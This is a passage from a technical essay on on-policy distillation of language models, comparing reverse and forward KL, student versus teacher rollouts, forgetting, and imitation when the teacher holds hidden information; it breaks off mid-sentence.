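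Thinking Machines ran an experiment that separates finding a strategy from copying it. It trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with RL for 70 steps and used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. On-policy distillation brought the copy to the teacher's level in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines infers that RL spends most of its compute searching for strategies, and that a student can skip this search if it only needs the final strategy. Distillation therefore saves compute for a developer that already has a good teacher, but the experiment is not evidence that distillation could have found the strategy itself.

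Thinking Machines also tried to replicate the Qwen3 result. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base using SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from another reasoning model, and the student scored 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts with four student answers each. Thinking Machines estimated that gaining the same ten points through more SFT would have taken 9 times as much compute if the teacher's answers already existed, and 30 times as much if the developer had to generate them.

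Thinking Machines extrapolated the trend from its existing runs to 2 million prompts instead of running that longer SFT, and it concedes that the trend might not hold that far.

The estimate also covers only the last ten points. The compute figures for the 2-million-prompt run appear to leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both methods need. Adding the compute for those prompts to both totals reduces the factor of 9 to about 3.4 and the factor of 30 to about 4.4. For a developer starting from a base model, the saving is still good but much smaller.

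According to a side note, the teacher in the experiment was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, although the cost estimate assumes the larger model. The student was the same size as the teacher, so the result provides little evidence about a student that is too small to copy its teacher.

Off-policy distillation, which trains the student on a fixed set of teacher outputs, can also take an 8-billion-parameter model well past 70%. Thinking Machines itself cites DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size that learned off-policy from a different teacher and scores 86% on the same test. Nobody has published the number of prompts it needed, so we can't tell from this result which method is more efficient.

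Yang and colleagues provide a comparison that needs no extrapolation. They used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train two small Qwen3 models on difficult maths problems, and averaged the results over four sets of competition problems.

| Student | Before training | SFT on teacher outputs | On-policy distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 8.8% | 13.5% | 23.1% | 59.7% |
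| 4 billion parameters | 15.4% | 35.1% | 42.6% | 59.7% |

On-policy distillation wins clearly at both sizes, but even the larger student remains 17 points below its teacher. (The next section takes up whether the student-written text is what makes the difference.)

Most of these experiments don't test whether on-policy distillation can fully replace imitation. Yang and colleagues began with models that had already been through Alibaba's post-training. Agarwal and colleagues and Gu and colleagues fine-tuned their students first, and *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) uses 20,000 teacher-written solutions before moving to 50,000 prompts that the student answers itself. In these recipes, imitation makes the student good enough that its own attempts are worth scoring. The exception is an experiment by Thinking Machines, which distilled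 an RL-trained model back into a copy of its own base model with no SFT first. That teacher differed from the student only by 70 steps of RL, so the student's first attempts were probably already close enough to the teacher's.

### Why agreement is not the same as success

The frying-pan question mentioned earlier comes from SimpleBench, a set of questions with a catch. In this one, no ice cubes are left because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treated the question only as arithmetic. The teacher, which has 235 billion parameters and solves the problem correctly on its own, penalised the point where the student's reasoning went wrong. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from what came before it.

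Penalising a mistaken step but not the wrong answer it leads to can be right, because a student that avoids the step will no longer reach that answer. But this works only if the teacher gives the step a low probability. If the teacher would have made the same mistake, none of the student's tokens would score badly and training would not correct the mistake. A checker with the correct answer would reject the student's answer in either case.

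With a discount of zero, the training can also fail to discourage a bad choice even when the teacher gives low scores to the tokens that follow it. Suppose a proof can start with method A or method B. After A, the student writes what the teacher would, so its later tokens score zero. B is too hard for the student, and ten of its later tokens score −3 each. If the teacher and student both choose each method half the time, the opening token scores zero either way, and the training doesn't favor A. Under the sum that Gu and colleagues use, the opening token scores 0 for A and −30 for B. Song and Zheng cite a formal counterexample of this kind, in which the token-by-token update gives no credit to an early decision whose effects appear only later.

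It is still unclear which discount works best. Song and Zheng describe a 2026 method, γOPD, that makes the discount adjustable. In tests, the full sum made training unstable, but an intermediate discount performed better. This differs from what Thinking Machines found.

Even when summed in full, reverse KL measures only agreement with the teacher, and moving closer to a better teacher can make a student worse. Suppose a teacher writes a complete proof 60% of the time, a partial proof 10% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. These earn marks of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the teacher's average mark is 0.65. A small student cannot write complete proofs. Half its attempts are partial proofs and half are wrong, so its average mark is 0.25. The student minimises reverse KL by matching the teacher's 1:3 ratio of partial to wrong proofs, which makes 25% of its attempts partial and 75% wrong. This reduces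 the reverse KL from 1.06 to 0.92, but it also reduces the student's average mark from 0.25 to 0.125.

This artificial example shows why on-policy distillation addresses the claim about unfamiliar states but not the one about missing outcomes. A reward for marks would push this student towards partial proofs. In the experiments above, however, students improved a great deal by moving towards their teachers.

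Thinking Machines calls the reverse-KL reward "unhackable" because a low KL always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour. The repeated phrases that Gu and colleagues observed are a problem for this description. Once a text starts repeating itself, more repetition may well be the most probable continuation, but it is still useless. Gu and colleagues saw the problem especially in small students and used a different version of the objective, so it may be rarer in the newer recipe, but the definition of the reward doesn't exclude it.

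One response is to improve the teacher's advice in the states the student reaches. Song and Zheng describe two methods that train the teacher to continue the student's partial answers. SCOUT repeats this training as the student changes, while Prep-OPD does it once, before distillation starts.

Another is to add the missing outcome signal. Agarwal and colleagues combined GKD with RL, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

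$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{expected reward} \;-\; \alpha \times \text{gap between student and teacher}.$$

The test used news summaries and a reward for statements that follow from the article. The student's summaries became more factually consistent than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger, and also moved closer to human-written reference summaries. A larger α, which gives more weight to imitating the teacher, brought them even closer to the references but reduced the gain in factual consistency. A developer can therefore combine imitation with a reward, but needs to have a reward and decide how much weight to give it.

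### Reward extrapolation

Yang and colleagues tried to get past the teacher without adding a reward for outcomes. They start from the identity in the first section, which rewrites on-policy distillation as RL with the reward $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Ordinary distillation gives the two terms equal weight. Multiplying the reward by a factor λ changes the ideal student to

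$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda-1}.$$

When λ is above 1, the student moves further from the reference model than the teacher did, in the same direction. For example, suppose the reference model uses each of two methods half the time, and RL has taught the teacher to use the first 80% of the time. At λ = 1.25, the ideal student uses it about 85% of the time.

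In the main experiments, the teachers were copies of the student that had gone through RL in maths or programming. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Reward extrapolation, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Even after another 100 steps of RL, the maths teacher reached only 46.9%, which is less than the student achieved in 50 steps of extrapolation.

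The gains over the teacher are small and depend on the setting. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%, still far below the teacher's 59.7%. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens with misleadingly large log-ratios. The answers also got longer as λ increased.

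The method exaggerates whatever RL changed in the teacher. If those changes were improvements, exaggerating them slightly can help, but outcomes influence the student only through the teacher's earlier training, so nothing in the student's own training shows when the exaggeration has gone too far. Using the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference model isolates the changes better and improved the results further, but it takes more compute and requires access to that version.

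### Use in 2026 models

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that by March 2026, on-policy distillation had become a common part of training for models that reason or act as agents. They cite the reports on Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 as evidence of a shift towards this method or close variants of it. They describe on-policy distillation as a complement to off-policy distillation and RL. Song and Zheng use the open model DeepSeek-V4 as their representative case for the systems and resources needed to score student text with a teacher.

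Some developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialists instead of shrinking a large model. They train several copies of one model with RL, each in a different subject, and then distil them all back into the original. Yang and colleagues did this with their maths and programming teachers. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the single student scored 46.4% in maths and 60.6% in programming, close to the specialists' 46.0% and 61.2%. Extrapolation raised the student's scores to 47.7% and 62.0%.

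Merging specialists is easier than compressing a large model. The student has the same architecture as its teachers and starts from the same parameters, so it can represent what each of them learned, and its early attempts are similar to theirs. Merging still relies on RL for anything new, because each specialist must first learn its subject from outcomes.

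## Is it the student's own outputs that make the difference?

On-policy distillation usually beat SFT in the comparisons so far, but the two methods differed in more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, for example, one version of the student learned from its own rollouts through reverse KL, and the other learned from the teacher's rollouts through forward KL. Such comparisons may also change the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Any of these differences could produce the gap. The cause matters in practice because a developer must generate student rollouts throughout training but can reuse a fixed set of teacher texts.

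A developer with access to the teacher's full next-token probabilities can vary the source of the text and the KL direction separately, for instance by using reverse KL on the teacher's text or forward KL on the student's.

### Changing one thing at a time

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested all four combinations at two learning rates, 0.00001 and 0.00005. Their main students were 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teachers, and they repeated the tests with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models from one family often have similar knowledge, so they first trained a separate teacher for each task to make sure it had knowledge the student lacked.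 Each student trained for 150 steps, with three random seeds per setting.

Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy setting scored 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% regardless of the learning rate or which model wrote the text. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

The medical task shows how easily a narrower comparison could mislead.

| Loss and learning rate | Student's text | Teacher's text |
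|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, lower rate | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Reverse KL, lower rate | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Forward KL, higher rate | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL, higher rate | 59.3% | 46.0% |

At the lower rate, the benefit of using the student's own text depends on the direction of the KL. Student text is more than 60 points better than teacher text with reverse KL, but about one point worse with forward KL. The 5.7% figure is imprecise, since it varied a lot between seeds and rose to 27.0% when the teacher's texts were sampled at a higher temperature. The two conventional pairings, student text with reverse KL and teacher text with forward KL, score about the same at the lower rate. The table also shows that forward KL is less steady on a single task than the three-task average suggests.

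### Why reverse KL needs the student's own text

The explanation that Piskorz and colleagues give starts from the gradients. In a given state, let $z_a$ be the student's logit for token a. The two losses change with that logit as follows:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{forward KL}}{\partial z_a} = \pi_\theta(a) - \pi^*(a), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{reverse KL}}{\partial z_a} = \pi_\theta(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi^*(a)} - \text{reverse KL}\right].$$

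Training moves a token's logit in the direction opposite to the gradient. Under forward KL, the push on the logit is the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token, so it is never larger than 1, and it is strong wherever the models clearly disagree. Under reverse KL, the push is multiplied by the student's probability for the token.

In the arithmetic problem, the student might open with the correct "2" only 0.1% of the time and with "5" otherwise, while the teacher opens with "2" 99% of the time. Forward KL would then push the logit of "2" up with a force of 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989. Reverse KL in this state is 4.59, so its push would be 0.001 × (6.90 + 4.59) = 0.011, which is 86 times weaker.

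Teacher-written text contains many states where the main thing to learn is a token that the student rarely writes. Forward KL can teach the student to write that token, but reverse KL mostly can't. Reverse KL is good at suppressing tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher gives low probability, and the student's own rollouts lead to the states where this happens.

Reverse KL can also produce very large updates. If the student gives a token a probability of one half and the teacher gives it one in a million, the push on that token is 3.5, rising to 6.9 if the teacher's probability is one in a trillion. Under forward KL, the push is 0.5 in both cases. For whole training sets, Piskorz and colleagues prove that two sources of text that lead to similar states must also produce similar forward-KL updates, as long as the logits don't change too steeply with the parameters.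 Reverse KL has no such guarantee, because one rare state with an extreme ratio can dominate the update.

The theorem shows that reverse KL can be sensitive to the source of the text, but not which source is better. To find out, Piskorz and colleagues wrote the Countdown training texts with a blend of the two models:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\; \pi^*(a)^{(1-\lambda)/2}.$$

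The teacher generates the text at λ = −1 and the student generates it at λ = 1. Values outside this range exaggerate the difference between them. Forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy at every λ tested. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL did well on text that leaned towards the student and badly on text that leaned towards the teacher. At the higher rate, reverse KL was unstable and sometimes collapsed.

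Students can reach similar final scores through very different training, though. Between steps 10 and 20, students trained by forward KL on their own science and medical answers wrote almost random tokens. The measured gap to the teacher was small at that point only because the teacher couldn't predict the next token in such text either. The students then recovered from the start of the answer towards the end. As their first tokens improved, the teacher could give useful probabilities for the next ones. By step 50 they averaged 37% on science and 56% on medicine.

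### Where the student's own text did help

Piskorz and colleagues also tested the Countdown students on a harder version of the puzzle, with four numbers instead of the three they had trained on. Students that had trained on more of their own text had 10–15% higher accuracy under both KL directions. Because the gain appears with both losses, it is the study's best evidence that the source of the text matters in itself. This may be because harder puzzles involve more wrong turns and only the on-policy students had practised what to write after one, but the study did not test that explanation.

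The advantage did not reliably last. Piskorz and colleagues then trained the students on four-number puzzles with RL for 300 steps. Students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. The students that reached the highest final rewards had been distilled on teacher text, with forward KL at the lower learning rate or reverse KL at the higher one, even though they had started near 0%. In this small test, the students that had only copied a teacher's text learned the most from outcomes, which is some evidence against the charge that imitation leaves a student unable to learn from its own experience.

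The training methods also differed in what else the student picked up. When the teacher was told to reason in Spanish, students trained on its text started answering in Spanish, as did students trained on their own text with forward KL. Only students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. This is likely because a teacher reading an English half-answer still gives high probability to continuing in English, so the student can reach a low reverse KL without changing language. Whether this resistance is good depends on whether the developer wants the student to adopt the teacher's habits.

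The main weakness of the study is that its answers are short. The teachers' answers in the three main tasks averaged 94 to 135 tokens, and compounding error should matter most in long ones. A further experiment used maths problems with teacher answers averaging 622 tokens. On-policy distillation with reverse KL did best there, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 59.0%. But each setting was run only once, and Piskorz and colleagues picked the best checkpoint using the same test whose results they report. The teacher was also a maths-trained model of the student's own size, so the experiment does not test a small student copying a large teacher on long answers. The study therefore leaves open whether the student's own text explains the larger gains in competition maths.

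*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from that setting. It compares fresh student rollouts with rollouts that the student generated once, before training. After the first update, the stored rollouts are no longer strictly on-policy, because they come from an older version of the student. The scores below are on AIME'24.

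| Student | SFT | Fresh student rollouts | Stored student rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.5% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% |

The stored rollouts did at least as well in maths, although the smaller student did somewhat worse with them in programming (5.8% against 7.5% on one version of the test). So it seems a student can get much of the benefit without generating new text at every step. The comparison with SFT changes both the loss and the text, so it doesn't show which of them produced the gain.

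### Does the student's own text prevent forgetting?

Training on a new task can damage abilities that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Two 2025 papers about RL, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, argue that on-policy training causes less forgetting than SFT. According to Di and colleagues, *RL's Razor* attributes this to RL's tendency to find solutions close to the starting model, while *Retaining by Doing* attributes it to on-policy data together with RL's tendency to concentrate on a few good answers.

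Piskorz and colleagues tested the part of this claim that concerns the data, using seven benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks. The Llama students' average score changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The source of the text made much less difference. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on teacher text forgot slightly less in nearly every matched comparison. The learning rate also largely determined how many parameters stayed almost unchanged, a pattern that other researchers had attributed to on-policy training.

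Learning the new task didn't require much forgetting, either. Forward KL at the lower rate gave top scores on the training tasks with almost no loss elsewhere.

This evidence counts against the idea that a student keeps its old abilities simply because it wrote the training text itself. It is compatible with the claim that RL forgets less than SFT, because RL also has a different objective and source of feedback, and either could protect old abilities.

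### Two ways to average several teachers

Di and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a student might forget differently under the two kinds of distillation. They consider a student that learns from several teachers in turn, where the goal is to end up as close as possible to all of them on average. The student as it was before training can count as one of the teachers, so the setting also covers a student that learns from one external teacher and needs to keep its old abilities.

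If closeness means forward KL, the ideal student's probability for an answer is the weighted arithmetic average of the teachers' probabilities. If it means reverse KL, the ideal student is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{forward}}(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y \mid x), \qquad \pi_{\text{reverse}}(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i p_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}.$$

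Here $p_i$ is teacher $i$'s policy, and $w_i$ is its weight, which is larger for teachers that handle this kind of prompt more often.

Suppose two equally weighted teachers answer a question that has two possible answers. One teacher is an expert that gives the right answer 99% of the time.

| Second teacher | Its probability of the right answer | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
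| Knows nothing | 50% | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| Confidently wrong | 0.0001% | 49.5% | 1.0% |

The geometric average handles the ignorant teacher better. That teacher gives both answers the same probability, so its contribution cancels when the averages are rescaled to sum to 1. In the arithmetic average, its 50% on the wrong answer pulls the result toward 50%. The same thing happens when a student learns a subject from one teacher and later trains with others that haven't learned it. This difference between the averages could explain why a student sometimes forgets less with on-policy distillation.

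The result reverses with the confidently wrong teacher. Multiplying by a near-zero factor makes the whole product close to zero, however large the other factors are, while adding a near-zero number to a sum leaves the expert's share intact.

The expert also has to be confident enough for the geometric average to help. In an example with ten possible answers and 90% of the weight on the expert, the geometric average is better only if the expert gives the right answer a probability above about 76%.

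Long answers create another difficulty for reverse KL. In Di and colleagues' example, each token is "a" or "b", and the expert starts with the correct "a" 99% of the time. After an "a" it nearly always continues with "a", while after a "b" it picks the remaining tokens at random. A second teacher, with 10% of the weight, picks every token at random. Taking the geometric average raises the expert's probabilities to the power 0.9, which lifts small probabilities relative to large ones. After a "b" there are many improbable continuations, so these small increases add up. Working through the example gives an ideal reverse-KL student that opens correctly 98% of the time in a one-token answer, 85% in a 40-token answer and only 11% in a 100-token answer. The arithmetic average opens correctly 94% of the time at any length.

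This calculation applies to reverse KL over whole answers. Thinking Machines' recipe ignores later tokens, so the growing pull towards "b" should not arise there. The theory also always pairs teacher text with forward KL and student text with reverse KL, so its averages describe the effect of the loss, not of who wrote the text. The experiments by Piskorz and colleagues bring out this distinction. In those experiments, with one teacher at a time, the loss affected forgetting much less than the learning rate did.

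### When the teacher's scores mislead the student

On-policy distillation can fail completely, even with a strong teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, R1-Distill-1.5B, with each of two teachers. When the teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through further RL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The student did not improve at all when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the RL-trained copy.

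Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, using the RL-trained copy as the student. With R1-Distill-7B as its teacher, the student fell back to roughly its level before RL, although the teacher scored slightly higher than the RL-trained copy. Using the student's own weaker, pre-RL version as the teacher had almost the same effect. They conclude that a higher score may mean only that a larger model fits the same training data better. In the states the student reaches, the large and small members of the family assign high probability to nearly the same tokens, so the student learns the family's way of reasoning and loses what RL had added.

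The teacher also has to reason in a way the student can follow. One comparison used a 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student and two 4-billion-parameter teachers, one made by applying RL to a base model and the other post-trained by Alibaba. The two teachers scored about the same, but the first worked better. Its most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation (2026)* also reports that a large gap between teacher and student can make the teacher's scores noisy and harmful. In its experiments, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with RL gave persistently misleading scores, while a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained the same way eventually produced the best student. RL training evidently doesn't make a model a good teacher for every student.

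One remedy is to start with ordinary imitation. Li and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model write 200,000 answers and trained the base student on them with SFT before starting on-policy distillation. This student did better than one that skipped SFT, and the difference lasted throughout training. The student without SFT got no other training in its place, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

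The other problem is that the teacher's advantage shrinks as the student's partial answer gets longer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was 2 points. The decline may be smaller for typical answers, because the student had probably already gone wrong in many of these very long ones. This weakens the case for on-policy distillation as a remedy for compounding error, because the teacher often can't recover either when it takes over late in a long, muddled answer.

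The effect also appeared in training. Limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per answer gave the best results, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 tokens became unstable late in training. In the 15,000-token runs, the instability appeared first at the ends of answers and then spread towards the beginning.

Even in shorter answers, much of the teacher's advice has little to do with success. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, measured this without training anything. At each point where the student could continue in several ways, they let it finish the answer many times after each candidate token and recorded how often it succeeded. From these success rates they calculated the update that would most improve the student's chances:

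$$\pi_\theta(a)\left(P_{\text{success}}(a) - \text{average } P_{\text{success}}\right).$$

The distillation update has the same form, with the teacher's log-ratio in place of the success rate, so the two updates can be compared directly on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

For a 1.7-billion-parameter student answering true-or-false reading questions, the average agreement was 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones. Other combinations of student and task showed the same pattern, although for this student on a broader knowledge test the difference in averages could have been due to chance. The values are close to zero because teachers often penalize differences in style, such as "four" instead of "4". Their useful guidance is mostly on wrong answers, where a student needs it. However, the measure counts only what helps the student as it is now, so it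 gives no credit for a step that the student can't yet use but could learn to.

### Does the student need the teacher at all?

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, go further and argue that most of the improvement may not come from the teacher. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B without its "thinking mode", which produces long reasoning before an answer. The teacher's score for the final answer had the wrong sign, favouring a wrong answer or penalising a right one, 30.6% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter one. Yet a student trained only on answers with wrongly signed scores improved about as much as one trained on all the answers.

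The error rates are less of a problem than they seem because the teacher may already have penalised the mistake that led to a wrong answer, as in the frying-pan example.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Ding and Zhang removed the teacher and gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens in each answer to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. Accuracy on AIME'24 rose about as much as with real distillation. When they made the penalty larger at points where the student was more uncertain, accuracy reached 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. A fixed positive score of 0.2 made the student produce garbled text.

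Penalising a token mostly raises the probability of other tokens that are already likely, so the procedure reinforces what the student already tends to do and can help only if the student's usual choices are good. They probably were in this case, since Qwen3 models learn long reasoning from larger models before release, and the students' answers grew to about 12,000 tokens during Ding and Zhang's training. The penalties plausibly mainly restored an ability that the students had gained from earlier distillation. Piskorz and colleagues chose the older Qwen2.5 models for their study because of this possible confound. It may also affect other experiments that start from finished Qwen3 models, including Yang and colleagues' comparison with SFT.

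A general tendency to drop unlikely tokens also can't explain every case, because the result sometimes depends on the choice of teacher. It would not explain why one teacher helped R1-Distill-1.5B and another had no effect, or why Li and colleagues' RL-trained student fell back to its old level.

Students may be learning something other than correct answers from a teacher, though. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty (2026)* found that a teacher with additional RL training helped even on problems it couldn't solve, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems it always solved. The paper proposes that students learn where to be confident and where to keep several options open. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation (2026)* reports something similar for a teacher with extra text in its prompt. Students improved substantially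 even when that text contained solutions to the wrong problems, and in some settings they improved more than with solutions to the right ones.

Giving a model more attempts per problem isn't enough to tell whether it has gained a new ability or sharpened an old one. The Qwen3 report found that on-policy distillation increased the share of maths problems a model solved at least once in 64 tries, whereas RL from the same starting point did not. But Ding and Zhang's method, which uses no teacher, more than doubled the share solved in 32 tries, so a rise in this measure doesn't show that anything came from the teacher.

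A cleaner test is to give the teacher something that the student cannot already have. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge (2026)* does this with artificial tasks, separately varying the teacher's extra facts and its extra skills for combining facts. The conclusion in its title fits how the method works, because the teacher cannot reward an unfamiliar fact that the student never writes. Teacher-written text does not have this limit because it already contains the fact.

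## What goes wrong when the teacher knew something the student does not?

A student can copy an informed teacher perfectly and still fail, because the teacher acted on a fact that the student cannot see. The student may treat its own guesses as if the teacher had made them, and so become certain without evidence. It also never learns to look for the fact, since a teacher that already knows it has no reason to look. Training on the student's own rollouts can correct the false certainty, but it does not teach the student to look for the fact.

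### Taking a guess for evidence

Suppose a game has two doors. One pays out with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and a coin toss before each game decides which is which. The teacher knows which door is better and always opens it, so it earns 0.6 per round on average. The student trains on recordings of many such games, which show the doors opened and the payouts but not the result of the coin toss.

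In each recording, the teacher opens the same door from the first round to the last. A student that copies the teacher perfectly therefore picks a door at random and stays with it even when it keeps losing, because the teacher also kept to its door through losing streaks. Half the time the student has picked the worse door, so it averages 0.5 per round.

Ortega and colleagues, whose prize-or-frog example is a one-round version of this game, trace the mistake to a single term. Let θ be the hidden fact (which door is better), a the door opened and o the payout. The two ways of updating on a round are

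$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The formula on the left conditions on the action. It is right for someone watching the teacher, because an informed teacher's choice is strong evidence about θ, and $P(a \mid \theta)$ measures that evidence. The formula on the right treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), meaning that whoever chose it did not know θ. That choice gives no evidence about θ, so $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out and only the payout is left as evidence.

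Suppose the student has opened the left door ten times and it has paid out three times. That sequence has probability 0.6³ × 0.4⁷ if left is the better door and 0.4³ × 0.6⁷ if it is the worse one. The ratio of the first to the second is (2/3)⁴, or about 0.198, so a learner that updates only on payouts gives the left door a probability of 0.198/1.198, or about 0.165, of being the better one. The perfect copy still gives it a probability of 1, because the teacher never opens the worse door.

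A less reliable teacher barely helps. If the teacher opened the better door 90% of the time, each opening of the left door would multiply the student's odds on "left" by 9, while a failure to pay would multiply them by only 2/3. After a losing round with the left door, the student's odds on it would therefore be six times higher than before.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar game with five slot-machine arms. The expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm paid 75% of the time and the others 25%. They ran each way of updating three times, for twenty rounds per run. When the imitator conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a wrong arm in the other two. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs only illustrate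 the effect, but the probabilities explain it. If the imitator conditions on its own actions, even a pull that pays nothing doubles the odds that the arm just pulled is the best one, relative to any other arm.

### Letting the student choose during training

More recordings can't correct this, because they never show an informed teacher reacting to a choice it would not have made. Ortega and colleagues propose that the student act during training while a teacher who knows θ names the action it would have taken instead. The student's own choice goes into the record, and the loss measures how well the student predicted the teacher's action.

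In the two-door game, when the student opens the left door, the teacher answers "right" in half of the games, so the student's choice is no longer a clue to which door is better. After ten openings of the left door and three payouts, the teacher answers "left" in about 16.5% of games with this history, so the student learns to open the left door with that probability. This is Thompson sampling, a known strategy for such problems. As payouts accumulate, the student settles on the better door and its average payout approaches the teacher's 0.6.

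DAgger collects its data the same way, but for a different reason. It helps little when the student can already predict the teacher exactly, whereas a student that lacks information the teacher had needs the teacher's answers no matter how well it predicts the recordings.

Training a student on the outcomes of its own attempts can also correct the false certainty, without a teacher. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on games in which an expert opened a padlock by flipping up to 15 switches. The expert always knew the whole 15-digit code, in which ten digits were fixed and five changed from game to game. The model could learn the fixed digits but had to guess the rest, and after guessing it predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the expert. The KL divergence between its predictions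 and the truth was 1.39. Further training on games the model had played itself, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced this to 0.18. The model became better calibrated, but its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in language models. A model that has no information about who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat the name in its own text as evidence that Maxwell is the author. They did not test this on full-scale language models, and the padlock result does not show how many of a chatbot's false statements arise this way.

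### When the student sees too much

A student can also learn the wrong cue from its teacher when nothing relevant is hidden. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings the light predicts braking very well, so a student that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. When that student drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake. A student that can't see the dashboard has to learn to watch for pedestrians, and it drives well.

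One experiment added the expert's previous action to the student's input in five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a simulated one-legged robot, and playing three Atari games, where the action appeared as a number on the screen. Students with and without this input had the same architecture and trained on the same demonstrations, and both copied the expert almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the students performed the tasks themselves, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the student with the extra input had a lower error on the held-back demonstrations but a worse score in the game.

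They also cite another group's driving results from the video game GTA V. A student that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, though both counts varied a lot). A student's loss on held-out teacher text may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act.

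As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, trying different subsets in the environment, and keeping the one that earns the most reward. For the car and the robot, this found the right inputs within tens of attempts. Asking the expert about states where different subsets led to different actions also helped in those two tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not work in the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) corrects the fault from recordings alone, but it relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading input.

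All of this evidence comes from control tasks. A language model can't simply ignore its earlier tokens, because it needs them to continue the text.

### Behaviour the teacher never shows

Suppose the student no longer misreads its own actions. It may still act badly, because the teacher's behaviour only makes sense for someone who has the teacher's information. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that if a student sees only z, and can represent any policy that depends on z, copying gives it the average of what the teacher would do in all the states that look like z:

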